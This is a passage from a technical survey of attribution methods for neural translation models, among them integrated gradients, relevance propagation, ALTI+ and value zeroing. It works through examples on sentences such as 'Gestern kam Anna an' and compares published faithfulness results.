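Completeness follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus, since the small changes along the line add up to the whole change. If "arrived" has a probability of 0.60 given the German sentence and 0.05 given the reference input, the scores of "Gestern", "kam", "Anna" and "an" add up to 0.55. Sundararajan and colleagues advise using completeness to check the approximation, by comparing the sum of the scores with the actual difference and taking more steps if the two disagree.

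Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate the difference from plain gradients with a function equivalent to $f(x) = \min(x, 1)$, which rises with slope 1 until $x = 1$ and is flat after that. At the input $x = 2$, the gradient is 0, although the function has risen from 0 to 1 between the reference 0 and the input. SmoothGrad with σ = 0.15 does not help, because a noisy copy of the input has a nonzero gradient only if it falls below 1, more than six standard deviations away. Integrated gradients averages the slope along the line from 0 to 2, which is 1 over the first half and 0 over the second, and multiplies the average of 0.5 by the distance of 2 to get 1, the full change in the function.

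| | $x = 2$ | $x = 1.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 | 0 |
| SmoothGrad, σ = 0.15 | 0.00 | 0.25 |
| Integrated gradients from 0 | 1 | 1 |

At $x = 1.1$, the noise moves about a quarter of the copies to the region below the bend at $x = 1$, where the slope is 1, so SmoothGrad gives about 0.25. With only 30 samples, anything from 0.17 to 0.33 would be normal. SmoothGrad can therefore correct for saturation only when it begins close to the input.

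Four steps are enough for integrated gradients here if each gradient is taken at the middle of its step. The points are 0.25, 0.75, 1.25 and 1.75, the slopes are 1, 1, 0 and 0, and the result is exactly 1. The formula above takes the gradient at the end of each step. With five steps, the points are 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0, and the result is 0.8, an error of 0.2 that the completeness check would detect.

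The method also works for "zwei Katzen", where either word alone was enough to make the English noun plural, and both the gradient and erasing either word gave zero. As the evidence from the two words increases together from 0 to 1, the score rises over the first half of the path and then stays at its maximum of 1. Each word gets an attribution of 0.5, and the two add up to the full score.

### What the axioms settle

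Sundararajan and colleagues used axioms to justify integrated gradients because they did not trust experiments to show whether an attribution method is correct. If removing highly ranked pixels lowers a model's score, the ranking may be right, or the score may have dropped because the altered image is unlike those the model was trained on. They found no test that could separate these causes.

Their first axiom, sensitivity, requires a non-zero score for a feature if the input and the reference differ only in that feature and produce different outputs. The plain gradient violates this axiom in the example above. The second, implementation invariance, requires the same scores for any two networks that produce the same output for every input. Two further axioms require that a feature scores zero if it has no effect on the function's output, and that the scores for a weighted sum of two functions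 are the weighted sum of their scores. The only methods that satisfy these two axioms, implementation invariance and completeness are those that integrate gradients along a path, or average such integrals over several paths. The straight line is the only single path that always treats interchangeable features equally.

The axioms fix the total attribution but do not fully determine how to divide it among the features. Sundararajan and colleagues consider $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with the input $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = 3$ and the reference 0. Integrated gradients gives the whole score of 1 to $x_1$ because $x_1$ is the smaller value along the line from the reference to the input. The Shapley-Shubik method, which moves the features one at a time and averages over every possible order, gives each feature one half. Sundararajan and colleagues call the preference for one result over the other "somewhat subjective".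 The same problem arises with German separable verbs. If a model needs both "kam" and "an" to produce "arrived" and has stronger evidence for "an", integrated gradients could attribute the word entirely to "kam".

### DeepLIFT and GradientSHAP

DeepLIFT is a related method that also measures change from a reference input. According to *Noiser* (2025), it compares each neuron's activation on the actual input with its activation on the reference and assigns contributions based on the difference. For $\min(x, 1)$, moving $x$ from a reference of 0 to 2 raises the output by 1, an average slope of one half. Multiplying this slope by the distance of 2 gives the correct result of 1 without evaluating the points in between.

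Because of the shortcut, DeepLIFT lacks implementation invariance. Sundararajan and colleagues built two small networks that compute the same function of two inputs but subtract a constant at different stages. For the inputs 3 and 1 and a reference of 0, integrated gradients gives 1.5 and −0.5 in both networks, while DeepLIFT gives those scores in one network and 2 and −1 in the other.

GradientSHAP draws a random reference from a collection and picks a random point between it and the input. It multiplies the gradient at that point by the difference between the input and the reference, then averages the results over many draws. In *Sequential Integrated Gradients*, Enguehard (2023) treats both methods as approximations of integrated gradients.

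### Two set-ups for translation

Sundararajan and colleagues applied integrated gradients to Google's 2016 LSTM translation system, attributing the probability of each output token to the source tokens. Their reference input kept the start and end markers and set all other embeddings to zero. When the system translated "good morning ladies and gentlemen" into German, "morgen" was attributed mostly to "morning" and "und" mostly to "and". They needed 100 to 1,000 steps to approximate the integral because the network was highly non-linear, whereas 20 to 300 were usually enough to bring the sum of the attributions within 5% of the correct total. This is the one example they published, and they remarked that the results make intuitive sense, which is evidence only that the attributions are plausible.

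He, Tu and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Understanding Neural Machine Translation with Word Importance*, wanted a single number for each source word. They used zero embeddings for the whole source sentence and 300 steps, and computed the contribution $\mathrm{IG}_m^n$ of source word $m$ to the probability of output word $n$. They then added up each source word's contributions and passed the sums through a softmax:

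$$I_m = \frac{\exp\left(\sum_n \mathrm{IG}_m^n\right)}{\sum_{m'} \exp\left(\sum_n \mathrm{IG}_{m'}^n\right)}$$

The invented attribution map for "Anna arrived yesterday" shows the effect. Its rows add up to 1.00 for "Gestern", 0.63 for "kam", 0.94 for "Anna" and 0.43 for "an", and the softmax turns them into 0.31, 0.22, 0.29 and 0.18. The softmax preserves the order, which is all that He and colleagues needed to choose words for their erasure tests. The sizes are harder to interpret, because a source word with no influence still gets a positive importance ($e^0 = 1$).

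The prefix complicates completeness in both set-ups, because only the source changes along the path. Suppose "gentlemen" has a probability of 0.90 after "ladies and", and still has 0.80 when the source embeddings are zero. The attributions of all the source words then sum to 0.10. This small total is correct, since the prefix accounts for most of the probability, but rescaling the column from 0 to 1 would hide it. Source words whose translations are easy to guess from the prefix will also tend to rank low in He and colleagues' measure.

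The target score matters more here than for the plain gradient, where probability and log-probability rank the source words identically. Here the rankings can differ, because the factor $P(w)$ between the two gradients changes along the path. Using probability gives more weight to the points where the model gives the output word a higher probability.

### What stands for a missing word

The usual reference for images is a black picture. For text, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend the all-zero embedding, because training tends to leave unimportant words with small embeddings. They concede that this embedding, unlike a black picture, is not a valid input.

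Every score depends on the choice of reference. If the reference for "Gestern kam Anna an" were "Heute kam Anna an" ("Anna arrived today"), three of the four words would be the same in both sentences. Their differences $x_k - x'_k$ would be zero, so "Gestern" would receive the whole change in the probability of "yesterday". That is a good answer to why the model wrote "yesterday" given this sentence and not the other. Smilkov and colleagues describe the same effect in images, where a map that multiplies gradients by pixel values can never highlight a black ball if black is 0.

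Models like BERT learn by predicting words hidden behind a mask token, so the mask token's embedding is a natural candidate for the baseline. Enguehard argues that the padding embedding, a common alternative, is not trained and could happen to lie close to a real word's embedding, while the mask token has replaced every kind of word during training. *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025), a study of a RoBERTa classifier, considers both, along with zeros and the average of all embeddings.

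Most translation systems do not have this option. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) uses the mask embedding for a model that was constantly exposed to it in training, but notes that left-to-right models have no trained equivalent and never learned to treat zeros or padding as missing information. The same is true of an encoder-decoder model trained only on sentence pairs.

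Recent work on such models uses makeshift solutions. *Real Images, Worse Judgments* (2026), which examines vision-language models, keeps the prompt template and special tokens and replaces only the user's text with padding. For a translation prompt, this would keep "Translate into English" and blank out the German. *XU-RS* (2026) uses Expected Gradients, which averages over real prompts as references. According to *FRInGe* (2026), this averaging makes the scores less dependent on any single reference. But the formula subtracts embeddings position by position, so every reference must be made as long as the actual prompt. This is awkward for translation, because the third word of one sentence has nothing to do with the third word of another.

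### Points that correspond to no word

The point halfway between the embedding of "Gestern" and the zero vector does not correspond to any word. In *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models*, Sanyal and Ren (2021) argue that gradients at such points may be unreliable because the model has only learned to handle real word embeddings. Their method replaces the straight line with a path that stays closer to real words. At each step, it selects a suitable neighbour of the current word, shifts any of the neighbour's coordinates that do not lie between those of the current word and the reference, and continues from the resulting point. In a DistilBERT sentiment classifier, this reduced the average distance between the path and the nearest real word from 0.344 to 0.229.

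Another problem with integrated gradients, according to Enguehard, is that moving all the words at once may give the intermediate sentence an entirely different meaning. His sequential integrated gradients moves one word at a time from the mask embedding to its real embedding and leaves the rest of the sentence unchanged.

Both papers tested their methods on the same kind of sentiment classifiers by removing the 20% of words that ranked highest and measuring how far the probability of the predicted class fell. For DistilBERT on the SST2 collection of film reviews, where larger falls are better:

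| Method | Padding as reference (Sanyal and Ren) | Mask as reference (Enguehard) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 0.112 | 0.112 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.053 | 0.170 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.216 | 0.303 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.248 | 0.445 |
| Discretized integrated gradients | 0.310 | 0.384 |
| Sequential integrated gradients | not tested | 0.473 |

Gradient × input has no reference and scores the same in both columns, which suggests that the two tests are comparable. The path through real words does better than the straight line when the reference is padding, but worse when it is the mask. The choice of reference made more difference than the choice of path, and Enguehard concludes that the gaps between words may matter less than Sanyal and Ren thought. *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (2024) later combined a path through real words with the mask as reference, again for sentiment classifiers.

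The sequential method moves only word $i$, so by its version of completeness, its scores add up to the target score of the full sentence minus that of the sentence with word $i$ masked. This difference is an erasure score, which a single forward pass with the word masked gives exactly, without any gradients. The good result in the table therefore supports masking words one at a time, and the method must miss whatever single erasures miss in "zwei Katzen".

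### Language models that translate

Most of the evidence on the reference and the path comes from classifiers. In *Jacobian Scopes*, Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026) tested integrated gradients on German-English translation with six language models of 1 to 4 billion parameters. They used an all-zero reference, 20 steps and the norm of each token's scores. They set the highest-ranked 5%, 10% and 20% of tokens to zero and measured how much the log-probability of the last word of the human translation fell.

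Integrated gradients nearly tied with an unsigned gradient × input on three models, did worse on two and better on one, Gemma-3 4B (1.34 against 1.17). Replacing the erased tokens with padding instead of zeros eliminated that lead (0.42 against 0.43), and integrated gradients did not lead on any of the other models either.

Liu and colleagues looked for the cause by examining the gradients along the integration path. Near the zero input, the gradients were large and concentrated on the first few positions, regardless of which words were there. They attribute this to attention sinks, early tokens that receive a large share of a language model's attention whatever their content. Further along the path, function words such as "and" often scored highest. Gradients from these points dominated the average, and in one English example they obscured "Columbia", the word that mattered for the prediction.

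This is a serious objection to the zero reference in language models, but not to every version of the method. Liu and colleagues did not try other references, and by taking norms they lost the sign and completeness. They also explained logits rather than probabilities. Using probabilities might reduce the problem, because points near the reference would get less weight if the output word is unlikely there. *GrAInS* (2025), which uses attribution to decide how to steer language and vision-language models, found integrated gradients the most reliable of the gradient methods it tried. For translation with current language models, though, the direct comparison gives little reason to use 20 steps instead of one.

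### The cost in passes

Every noisy copy and every step along a path needs its own forward pass, followed by one backward pass for each output token. For a source sentence and a translation of 20 tokens each, the full map takes:

| Method | Forward passes | Backward passes | Estimated time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 1 | 20 | 0.6 seconds |
| SmoothGrad, 30 samples | 30 | 600 | 18 seconds |
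| Integrated gradients, 300 steps | 300 | 6,000 | 3 minutes |
| Erasing each source token | 21 | 0 | 1.4 seconds |

The times are based on Liu and colleagues' measurements for one example on a single graphics card, 0.069 seconds for a forward pass and 0.027 for a backward pass. The backward pass is faster because it skips the derivatives for the model's own weights. Running several copies in parallel would shorten all four times, but erasure would still require far less computation than either averaging method.

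Researchers can often reduce the number of backward passes. The importance measure of He and colleagues needs only the sum over output words, and the gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients, so the sum of the output probabilities can serve as the target score. This requires one backward pass per step, 300 instead of 6,000. Fewer steps may also be enough. For a BERT sentiment classifier, Enguehard found that going from 50 to 250 steps reduced the error in completeness from 0.304 to 0.055 but hardly improved the choice of words, since removing the top words lowered the probability by 0.352 instead of 0.345.

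## Using hidden layers and attention to attribute to words

SmoothGrad and integrated gradients differentiate the translation model as a single function, from the output word down to the embeddings. The gradient passes through every layer and tends to become noisy in deep networks. In *AttnLRP*, Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024) blame this noise for the low faithfulness of gradient × input in large Transformers. Averaging reduces the noise but takes many extra passes through the model.

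Attribution methods can also use the model's internals. They can stop the backward pass at a hidden layer, so that the gradient passes through fewer non-linear steps. They can use the attention weights, which record where each position took its information from, to guide the attribution. They can also replace a misleading derivative with a different rule. Some of these methods divide the target score among all the words, so that the shares add up to that score.

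However, such methods depend on the architecture, and a new architecture may need new rules. In *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025) also point out that methods that divide up the score treat parts of the model as linear, for example by holding the attention weights constant. Gradients don't need this simplification, but they describe how the score would change rather than how the model produced it.

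### Gradient × activation

Each encoder layer outputs one vector $h_i$ per source position. Gradient × activation applies the formula for gradient × input to these vectors instead of the embeddings:

$$s_i = h_i \cdot \frac{\partial S}{\partial h_i}$$

At the input to the first layer, $h_i$ is the embedding, so the two methods are the same. (If $h_i$ also contains the position vector that the model adds to the embedding, the score gains a term for the position.) Nourbakhsh and colleagues therefore used the encoder's last layer, whose vectors the decoder attends to. They again took the norm of the products, so their scores have no sign.

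The decoder gets all its information about the source through the encoder's final vectors. The gradient with respect to these vectors passes through the decoder but not the encoder. When Nourbakhsh and colleagues gave attribution maps to a second translation model, this method's maps were the most useful of the gradient-based ones.

However, the scores belong to positions, and by this stage the vector at each position combines information from several words. If the final vector at "kam" scores 0.80 for the output word "arrived" and the one at "an" scores 0.05, "an" may still have mattered a great deal, because it could have influenced the output through the vector at "kam".

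In *Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation*, Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2022) estimated the amount of mixing using the ALTI method, explained below. In a German-English Transformer with six encoder layers, each token contributed on average 41% of the final vector at its own position, and the rest of the sentence contributed 59%. In M2M, a multilingual model with 12 encoder layers, the token's own share was just above 47%. These figures depend on the method. An earlier study of an encoder-only model estimated the share at about 10%, but the original token could still be identified from its final vector 93% of the time. A vector can therefore be recognisable as that of "kam" even if most of its content comes from other words.

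A late layer is an even worse choice with large language models. Only the last position's vector in the top layer affects the next token's logits, so the gradient at every other position in that layer is zero. Gradient × activation would attribute the entire translation step to the most recent token and none of it to the German sentence.

### Multiplying attention by gradients

Multiplying each attention weight by its own gradient corrects two weaknesses of the raw weights, which are the same for every candidate output word and can be large on an emptied token. Since a head's output is $z_t = \sum_j \alpha_{t,j} v_j$, the chain rule gives

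$$\alpha_{t,j}\,\frac{\partial S}{\partial \alpha_{t,j}} = \frac{\partial S}{\partial z_t} \cdot (\alpha_{t,j}\, v_j)$$

This is a linear estimate of how much the target score would fall if the head ignored position $j$ and kept its other weights. The product is close to zero when $v_j$ is, and it changes with the output word because $S$ does. For the first output step of the example sentence, one head might give these invented numbers:

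| | Gestern | Anna |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Gradient for the logit of "Anna" | −0.20 | 1.50 |
| Weight × gradient for "Anna" | −0.10 | 0.60 |
| Gradient for the logit of "Yesterday" | 1.40 | 0.25 |
| Weight × gradient for "Yesterday" | 0.70 | 0.10 |

The attention weights alone rank "Gestern" first for both candidates. The products link each candidate to the right source word.

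A Transformer has many heads and layers, and a complete method must combine them. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, first reduce each attention layer to a single table. They multiply the weights by their gradients, set negative products to zero and average over the $H$ heads:

$$\bar A = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H} \max\!\left(0,\; A_h \odot \frac{\partial S}{\partial A_h}\right)$$

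The symbol $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication. The gradients give more weight to heads that matter for the output, whereas a plain average would weight all heads equally.

The method then goes through the model from bottom to top and updates three tables. $R^{ee}$ records how much each source token has influenced each encoder position, $R^{dd}$ does the same for the prefix and the decoder positions, and $R^{de}$ records the influence of source tokens on decoder positions. At the start, each token influences only its own position, so $R^{ee}$ and $R^{dd}$ are identity matrices and $R^{de}$ is all zeros. The updates are:

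- Encoder self-attention: $R^{ee} \leftarrow R^{ee} + \bar A R^{ee}$
- Decoder self-attention: $R^{dd} \leftarrow R^{dd} + \bar A R^{dd}$ and $R^{de} \leftarrow R^{de} + \bar A R^{de}$
- Cross-attention: $R^{de} \leftarrow R^{de} + (\bar R^{dd})^{\top} \bar A\, \bar R^{ee}$

Each update adds to the old table because a Transformer layer adds its output to its input through a residual connection. The multiplication accounts for earlier mixing of information between tokens. For translation, the row of $R^{de}$ at the decoder position that predicts the next word would give that word's scores for the source tokens.

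The bars over $R^{ee}$ and $R^{dd}$ mark a rescaling step. Products of weights and gradients are usually small, so the identity matrix would outweigh them. Chefer and colleagues subtract the identity, rescale each row to sum to one, and add the identity back. Suppose the encoder has a single layer, with $\bar A$ equal to (0.02, 0.03) in the row for "kam" and (0.01, 0.04) in the row for "an". The rescaled rows of $\bar R^{ee}$ are (1.4, 0.6) and (0.2, 1.8). If the cross-attention row for "arrived" is (0.5, 0.1), and the decoder's self-attention is ignored, "kam" scores 0.5 × 1.4 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.72 and "an" scores 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 1.8 = 0.48. Without rescaling, they would score 0.51 and 0.12.

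The rescaling thus quadruples the score of "an". It assumes without measurement that a token's own identity and the mixing by attention deserve equal weight. The estimates of 41% and 47% by Ferrando and colleagues suggest that this is a reasonable guess for the encoder as a whole, though it may be far off for a particular word.

Chefer and colleagues mention machine translation as a use of encoder-decoder models, but their own encoder-decoder example was an object detector, in which each decoder position stands for a possible object in a picture. Achtibat and colleagues object that the method discards evidence against the output. In translation, it would miss source words like "nur", which lowered the probability of "should" in Ding and colleagues' example.

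In *The Inside Story*, Rei, Guerreiro and colleagues (2023) combined attention and gradients differently to explain COMET and UNITE, two neural metrics that rate the quality of translations. They multiplied each head's attention weights by the L2 norm of the gradients at its value vectors and combined the five best heads. They then tested whether high attribution scores fell on words that experts had marked as translation errors. The translations were from English into German and Russian and from Chinese into English. They measured the match by the area under the curve (AUC), where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For the version of UNITE that takes both the source and a human reference, the AUC was 0.606 for the gradient norm, 0.659 for attention and 0.693 for the combination.

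For COMET, the combination reached 0.669, slightly below the 0.679 for a method that only compares the translation's embeddings with the reference's. Rei and colleagues attribute the difference to the architectures. UNITE reads the sentences together, so attention can connect a wrong word with its counterpart, while COMET encodes each sentence separately.

This variant is less promising for a translation model. The gradient at a value vector is $\sum_t \alpha_{t,j}\, \partial S / \partial z_t$, which does not contain $v_j$, so a token with a large attention weight still scores highly even if its value vector carries little information. In the decoder's last layer, only the current step affects the next word, and the score becomes $\alpha_{t,j}^2\, \lVert \partial S / \partial z_t \rVert$. Within each head, the source tokens therefore rank in order of attention weight, whatever the output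 word, and the gradients change only how much each head counts.

### Relevance propagation

Relevance propagation starts with the target score and divides it among the units of the layer below, then divides each unit's share among the units below that, until it reaches the embeddings. A word's relevance is the sum of the shares assigned to the coordinates of its embedding. The total should stay the same at every layer, which is called conservation. The method comes from image classification, where it divided a class's score among the pixels.

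Under the basic rule, each unit passes its relevance down in proportion to what its inputs contributed. If input $x_i$ reaches unit $j$ with weight $w_{ij}$, its contribution is $z_{ij} = x_i w_{ij}$, and

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_k z_{kj}}\, R_j$$

If a unit has a relevance of 0.8 and its two inputs contributed 3 and 1, they receive 0.6 and 0.2. An activation function with one input and one output passes its relevance on unchanged.

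In a network of linear layers without constant terms and ReLU activations (which replace negative values with zero), the basic rule of relevance propagation gives the same result as gradient × input. If $R_j$ is $z_j\, \partial S/\partial z_j$, where $z_j$ is the sum of the contributions to unit $j$, then $z_j$ cancels in the rule and leaves $x_i \sum_j w_{ij}\, \partial S/\partial z_j$, which is $x_i\, \partial S/\partial x_i$. Relevance propagation therefore differs from gradient × input only when the model has other operations or the researcher chooses another rule.

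One reason to choose another rule is that contributions can cancel. With contributions of 3 and −2.9, the denominator is only 0.1, and a relevance of 0.8 turns into 24 and −23.2. A common fix adds a small number ε to the size of the denominator. Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2020), in *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation*, instead used the αβ-rule, which handles positive and negative contributions separately:

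$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = R_j \left( \alpha\, \frac{z_{ij}^{+}}{z_j^{+}} + \beta\, \frac{z_{ij}^{-}}{z_j^{-}} \right), \qquad \alpha + \beta = 1$$

Here $z_{ij}^{+}$ is the contribution if it is positive and zero otherwise, $z_j^{+}$ is the sum of the positive contributions to unit $j$, and the minus signs mark the negative counterparts. (A constant term in the layer counts as one more contribution.) For a relevance of 0.8 and contributions of 3 and −2, the rules give:

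| Rule | Input contributing 3 | Input contributing −2 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic rule | 2.4 | −1.6 |
| α = 1, β = 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| α = β = ½ | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Voita and colleagues set α = 1 and β = 0, so only positive contributions count. They had looked at maps with α = β = ½ and found the patterns unreasonable. This is understandable because, as the table shows, those settings give an input that opposes the output as much credit as one that supports it. But choosing a rule by how its maps look favours plausibility over faithfulness. Also, with β = 0, the method cannot show that a source word made an output word less likely.

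#### From the decoder to the encoder

Every decoder layer uses the encoder's output, so Voita and colleagues propagate relevance in two stages. They first pass it down through the decoder, and at each layer some of it goes to the encoder. They then pass the relevance that reached the encoder down to the source words.

Suppose the target score is rescaled to 1 and the decoder has two layers. The upper layer sends 0.4 to the encoder and 0.6 to the lower layer, which sends 0.3 to the encoder and 0.3 to the prefix. The source words then receive a total of 0.7 and the prefix words 0.3. Voita and colleagues chose this method mainly because its scores add up to the target score, which let them measure how much of a prediction came from the source and how much from the prefix. Gradient norms also give each word a score, but those scores do not add up to a fixed total.

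Their target score is the logit of the word the model ranks first, even when the prefix is a human translation or a random sentence. If the next word of the human translation is not the model's first choice, the relevance scores explain the model's choice rather than the human's.

*Visualizing and Understanding Neural Machine Translation* (2017), by a different Ding and three co-authors, had already applied relevance propagation to recurrent translation models with attention. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) used it to measure the importance of attention heads in a Transformer, so it propagated relevance back only to the encoder layer of interest, not to the words. According to Voita and colleagues, neither paper described any propagation rules beyond the original ones for image classifiers.

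#### Is it sound for attention?

Ding and colleagues thought relevance propagation was a natural fit for linking words, but doubted that it was mathematically sound for attention. They preferred gradients partly because of this doubt and partly because gradients are easier to implement. Two operations in an attention layer show how relevance propagation can go wrong.

The basic rule assumes that a unit adds up separate contributions, but attention multiplies a weight by a value, and a product can't be split that way. If the weight is 0.4 and the value is 2, their product is 0.8. Setting either one to zero would make the product zero, so each could be credited with the full 0.8. Gradient × input does credit both with 0.8, so the attributions add up to 1.6, twice the actual product.

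The other is the softmax that produces the weights. With $n$ inputs that are all zero, each output is still $1/n$, and no input can account for this part. Voita and colleagues approximate the softmax by a first-order Taylor expansion, with the all-zero input as the reference, and divide the constant part equally among the inputs:

$$z_{ij} = \frac{1}{n} f_j(0) + x_i\, \frac{\partial f_j}{\partial x_i}(x)$$

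They then apply the αβ-rule to these contributions. For example, a softmax with inputs 2 and 0 has a first output of 0.88. The contributions to that output are 0.25 + 0.21 = 0.46 from the first input and 0.25 from the second. If the output has a relevance of 0.8, the inputs receive 0.52 and 0.28, so the second input gets more than a third of the relevance although it is zero.

Achtibat and colleagues report that the versions from 2017 and 2020 can become numerically unstable at the softmax and do not preserve the total when multiplying weights by values. Arras and colleagues add that the Transformer version restores the total afterwards by rescaling. If so, the two shares still add up to one, but any distortion inside the attention layers affects how the total is divided between the source and the prefix.

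#### Later rules for attention

*XAI for Transformers* (2022) avoided both problems by treating the attention weights as constants. All the relevance of a product then goes to the value, and none to the softmax. But this leaves out how the model computed the attention weights. If "an" mattered because it led the decoder to attend to "kam", that contribution would be missing.

AttnLRP, from Achtibat and colleagues, gives half of a product's relevance to the weight and half to the value, so 0.8 becomes 0.4 and 0.4. For the softmax, with outputs $s_i$ and relevances $R_i$ at those outputs, the inputs receive

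$$R_i^{\text{in}} = x_i \Big( R_i - s_i \sum_j R_j \Big)$$

which is gradient × input for this one operation. In the example with inputs 2 and 0, and the relevance of 0.8 all on the first output, the first input receives 2 × (0.8 − 0.88 × 0.8) ≈ 0.19 and the second receives 0. The remaining 0.61 goes to the constant part of the softmax and no further.

Giving no credit to an input of zero makes sense, but it means the words' scores no longer add up to the logit. AttnLRP therefore gives up part of the property that led Voita and colleagues to choose relevance propagation. Achtibat and colleagues argue that the relevance is not lost, because it belongs to a constant in the model.

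Normalisation layers, which rescale each vector to a standard size, need their own rule because a Taylor expansion at the actual input would assign more than 99% of the relevance to the constant part. Both AttnLRP and the 2022 method treat the divisor in the normalisation as a constant, so the relevance passes through unchanged.

Arras and colleagues show that AttnLRP can run as a modified gradient × input. The software computes each product $ab$ as $\tfrac{1}{2}ab + \tfrac{1}{2}ab$ and treats the second half as a constant during the backward pass. The model's output stays the same, but the gradient through the product is halved, as the rule requires. The method therefore needs one forward pass and one backward pass per output word, like a plain gradient. Their version ran 1.5 to 2 times as fast as the original AttnLRP software. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) attaches the rules to the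 elementary operations that the software records during the forward pass, so they take less work to adapt to each new architecture. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026) uses the AttnLRP rules in language models that also process images.

Achtibat and colleagues tested AttnLRP in two ways. For next-word prediction with LLaMa 2-7b, they removed the highest-ranked tokens first and then, in a second run, the lowest-ranked first, and measured the area between the two curves of the model's confidence. A faithful ranking gives a large area. For question answering with Flan-T5-XL, an encoder-decoder model, they checked how often the top-ranked token was part of the correct answer in the text:

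| Method | LLaMa 2-7b, area | Flan-T5-XL, accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | −0.07 | 0.03 |
| Gradient × input | 0.18 | 0.60 |
| SmoothGrad | −2.22 | 0.05 |
| Integrated gradients | 4.05 | 0.10 |
| Attention × gradient (Chefer and colleagues) | 9.79 | 0.94 |
| Relevance, attention held constant | 7.85 | 0.91 |
| AttnLRP | 10.93 | 0.94 |

The methods that use the model's internals did far better than those that differentiate straight through it. SmoothGrad did worse here than the plain gradient, although it had greatly improved the maps of Ding and colleagues' small translation Transformer. On Flan-T5-XL, the model most like a translation system, AttnLRP tied with attention × gradient and was slightly ahead of the method that holds attention constant. Achtibat and colleagues found a much larger gain over the constant-attention method in a model with more complicated non-linear parts.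 Neither test involved translation, and the second measures plausibility, since the model may have used other words as well as the answer.

### ALTI+

ALTI+, a gradient-free method that Ferrando and colleagues developed for translation, measures how much each vector entering an attention layer contributes to each vector leaving it. It then multiplies these contributions from layer to layer.

Once the forward pass has fixed the attention weights and the divisor in the normalisation, the output of an attention layer is a sum of transformed input vectors, plus constants. Write $\tilde x_i$ for the output at position $i$ and $T_i(x_j)$ for the part that comes from position $j$. The part from position $i$ itself includes the residual connection. ALTI+ measures how close each part is to the whole, using the Manhattan distance, which adds up the absolute differences between coordinates:

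$$d_{ij} = \lVert \tilde x_i - T_i(x_j) \rVert_1, \qquad c_{ij} = \frac{\max(0,\, \lVert \tilde x_i \rVert_1 - d_{ij})}{\sum_k \max(0,\, \lVert \tilde x_i \rVert_1 - d_{ik})}$$

Suppose the output vector is (2, 1), the sum of (1.5, 0.5) from "kam" and (0.5, 0.5) from "an". The size of the output is 3. The distance from the output is 1 for "kam" and 2 for "an". Subtracting these distances from 3 leaves 2 and 1, so the contributions are two thirds and one third. An emptied token contributes a vector close to zero, which is nearly the output's full size away from the output, so its score is close to zero no matter how much attention it gets. A part that points away from the output also scores zero, so ALTI+, like the αβ-rule with β = 0, has no negative scores.

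Each layer yields a table of contributions whose rows add up to one. Multiplying the tables of successive layers follows every path by which information from a word can reach a later vector. Suppose the final encoder vector at "kam" consists of 0.8 "kam" and 0.2 "an", and the one at "an" of 0.3 "kam" and 0.7 "an". If an output step draws on these two vectors with weights 0.6 and 0.4, the words receive

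$$0.6 \times (0.8,\, 0.2) + 0.4 \times (0.3,\, 0.7) = (0.60,\, 0.40)$$

The words get the same scores as the positions because "kam" and "an" each pass 0.12 to the other. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the word scores would be (0.75, 0.25), so the word "kam" would score lower than its position. ALTI+ thus makes a correction that gradient × activation at the last encoder layer does not.

The decoder needs an extra step, since its vectors contain information from both the source and the prefix. In each decoder layer, ALTI+ splits the output between the encoder's vectors and the vectors from the layer below, then traces the latter back in the same way. Suppose the first decoder layer draws 0.7 from the source and 0.3 from the prefix at every position. If the second layer draws 0.4 directly from the source and 0.6 from the first layer's vectors, the source's total is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.82 and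 the prefix's is 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18. Counting the whole 0.6 as prefix would greatly overstate the prefix's influence.

ALTI+ leaves out the feed-forward layers, which transform each position's vector separately after attention has mixed the vectors. It also stops at the decoder's final vector, before the model turns it into logits. Ferrando and colleagues acknowledge that it therefore cannot explain individual output words as gradients can. At the first step of the example, ALTI+ gives "Anna" and "Yesterday" the same map, which shows what went into the decision but not what favoured one word over the other. Ding and colleagues criticised attention weights for the same problem.

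### Value zeroing

Value zeroing, which Mohebbi and colleagues introduced in 2023, changes the model instead of breaking down its vectors. It sets the value vector of token $j$ to zero in an attention layer, leaves the queries and keys alone, and recomputes the layer's output at position $i$. The score is one minus the cosine of the angle between the old and the new output:

$$C_{ij} = 1 - \cos(\tilde x_i^{\,\neg j},\, \tilde x_i)$$

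where $\tilde x_i^{\,\neg j}$ is the output without token $j$'s value. Because the layer actually runs again, the method does not have to assume that the layer is linear.

If the output is again (2, 1) and nothing else in the layer changes, removing the (1.5, 0.5) from "kam" gives a score of 0.05, and removing the (0.5, 0.5) from "an" gives 0.01. The order is the same as with ALTI+, but the ratio is about five to one instead of two to one. If each word instead contributed (1, 0.5), removing either would halve the output without changing its direction, so both would score zero. ALTI+ would give each word one half. Value zeroing can therefore miss words that supply the same information.

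Nourbakhsh and colleagues averaged the scores over the layers. Unlike ALTI+'s multiplication, averaging does not track a word's information after it moves to another position, so a high score for the vector at "kam" in a late layer may be due to "an". Value zeroing also measures changes in a hidden vector rather than in the score of an output word, so it too cannot distinguish between "Anna" and "Yesterday" as candidates for the same step.

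### From hidden vectors to logits

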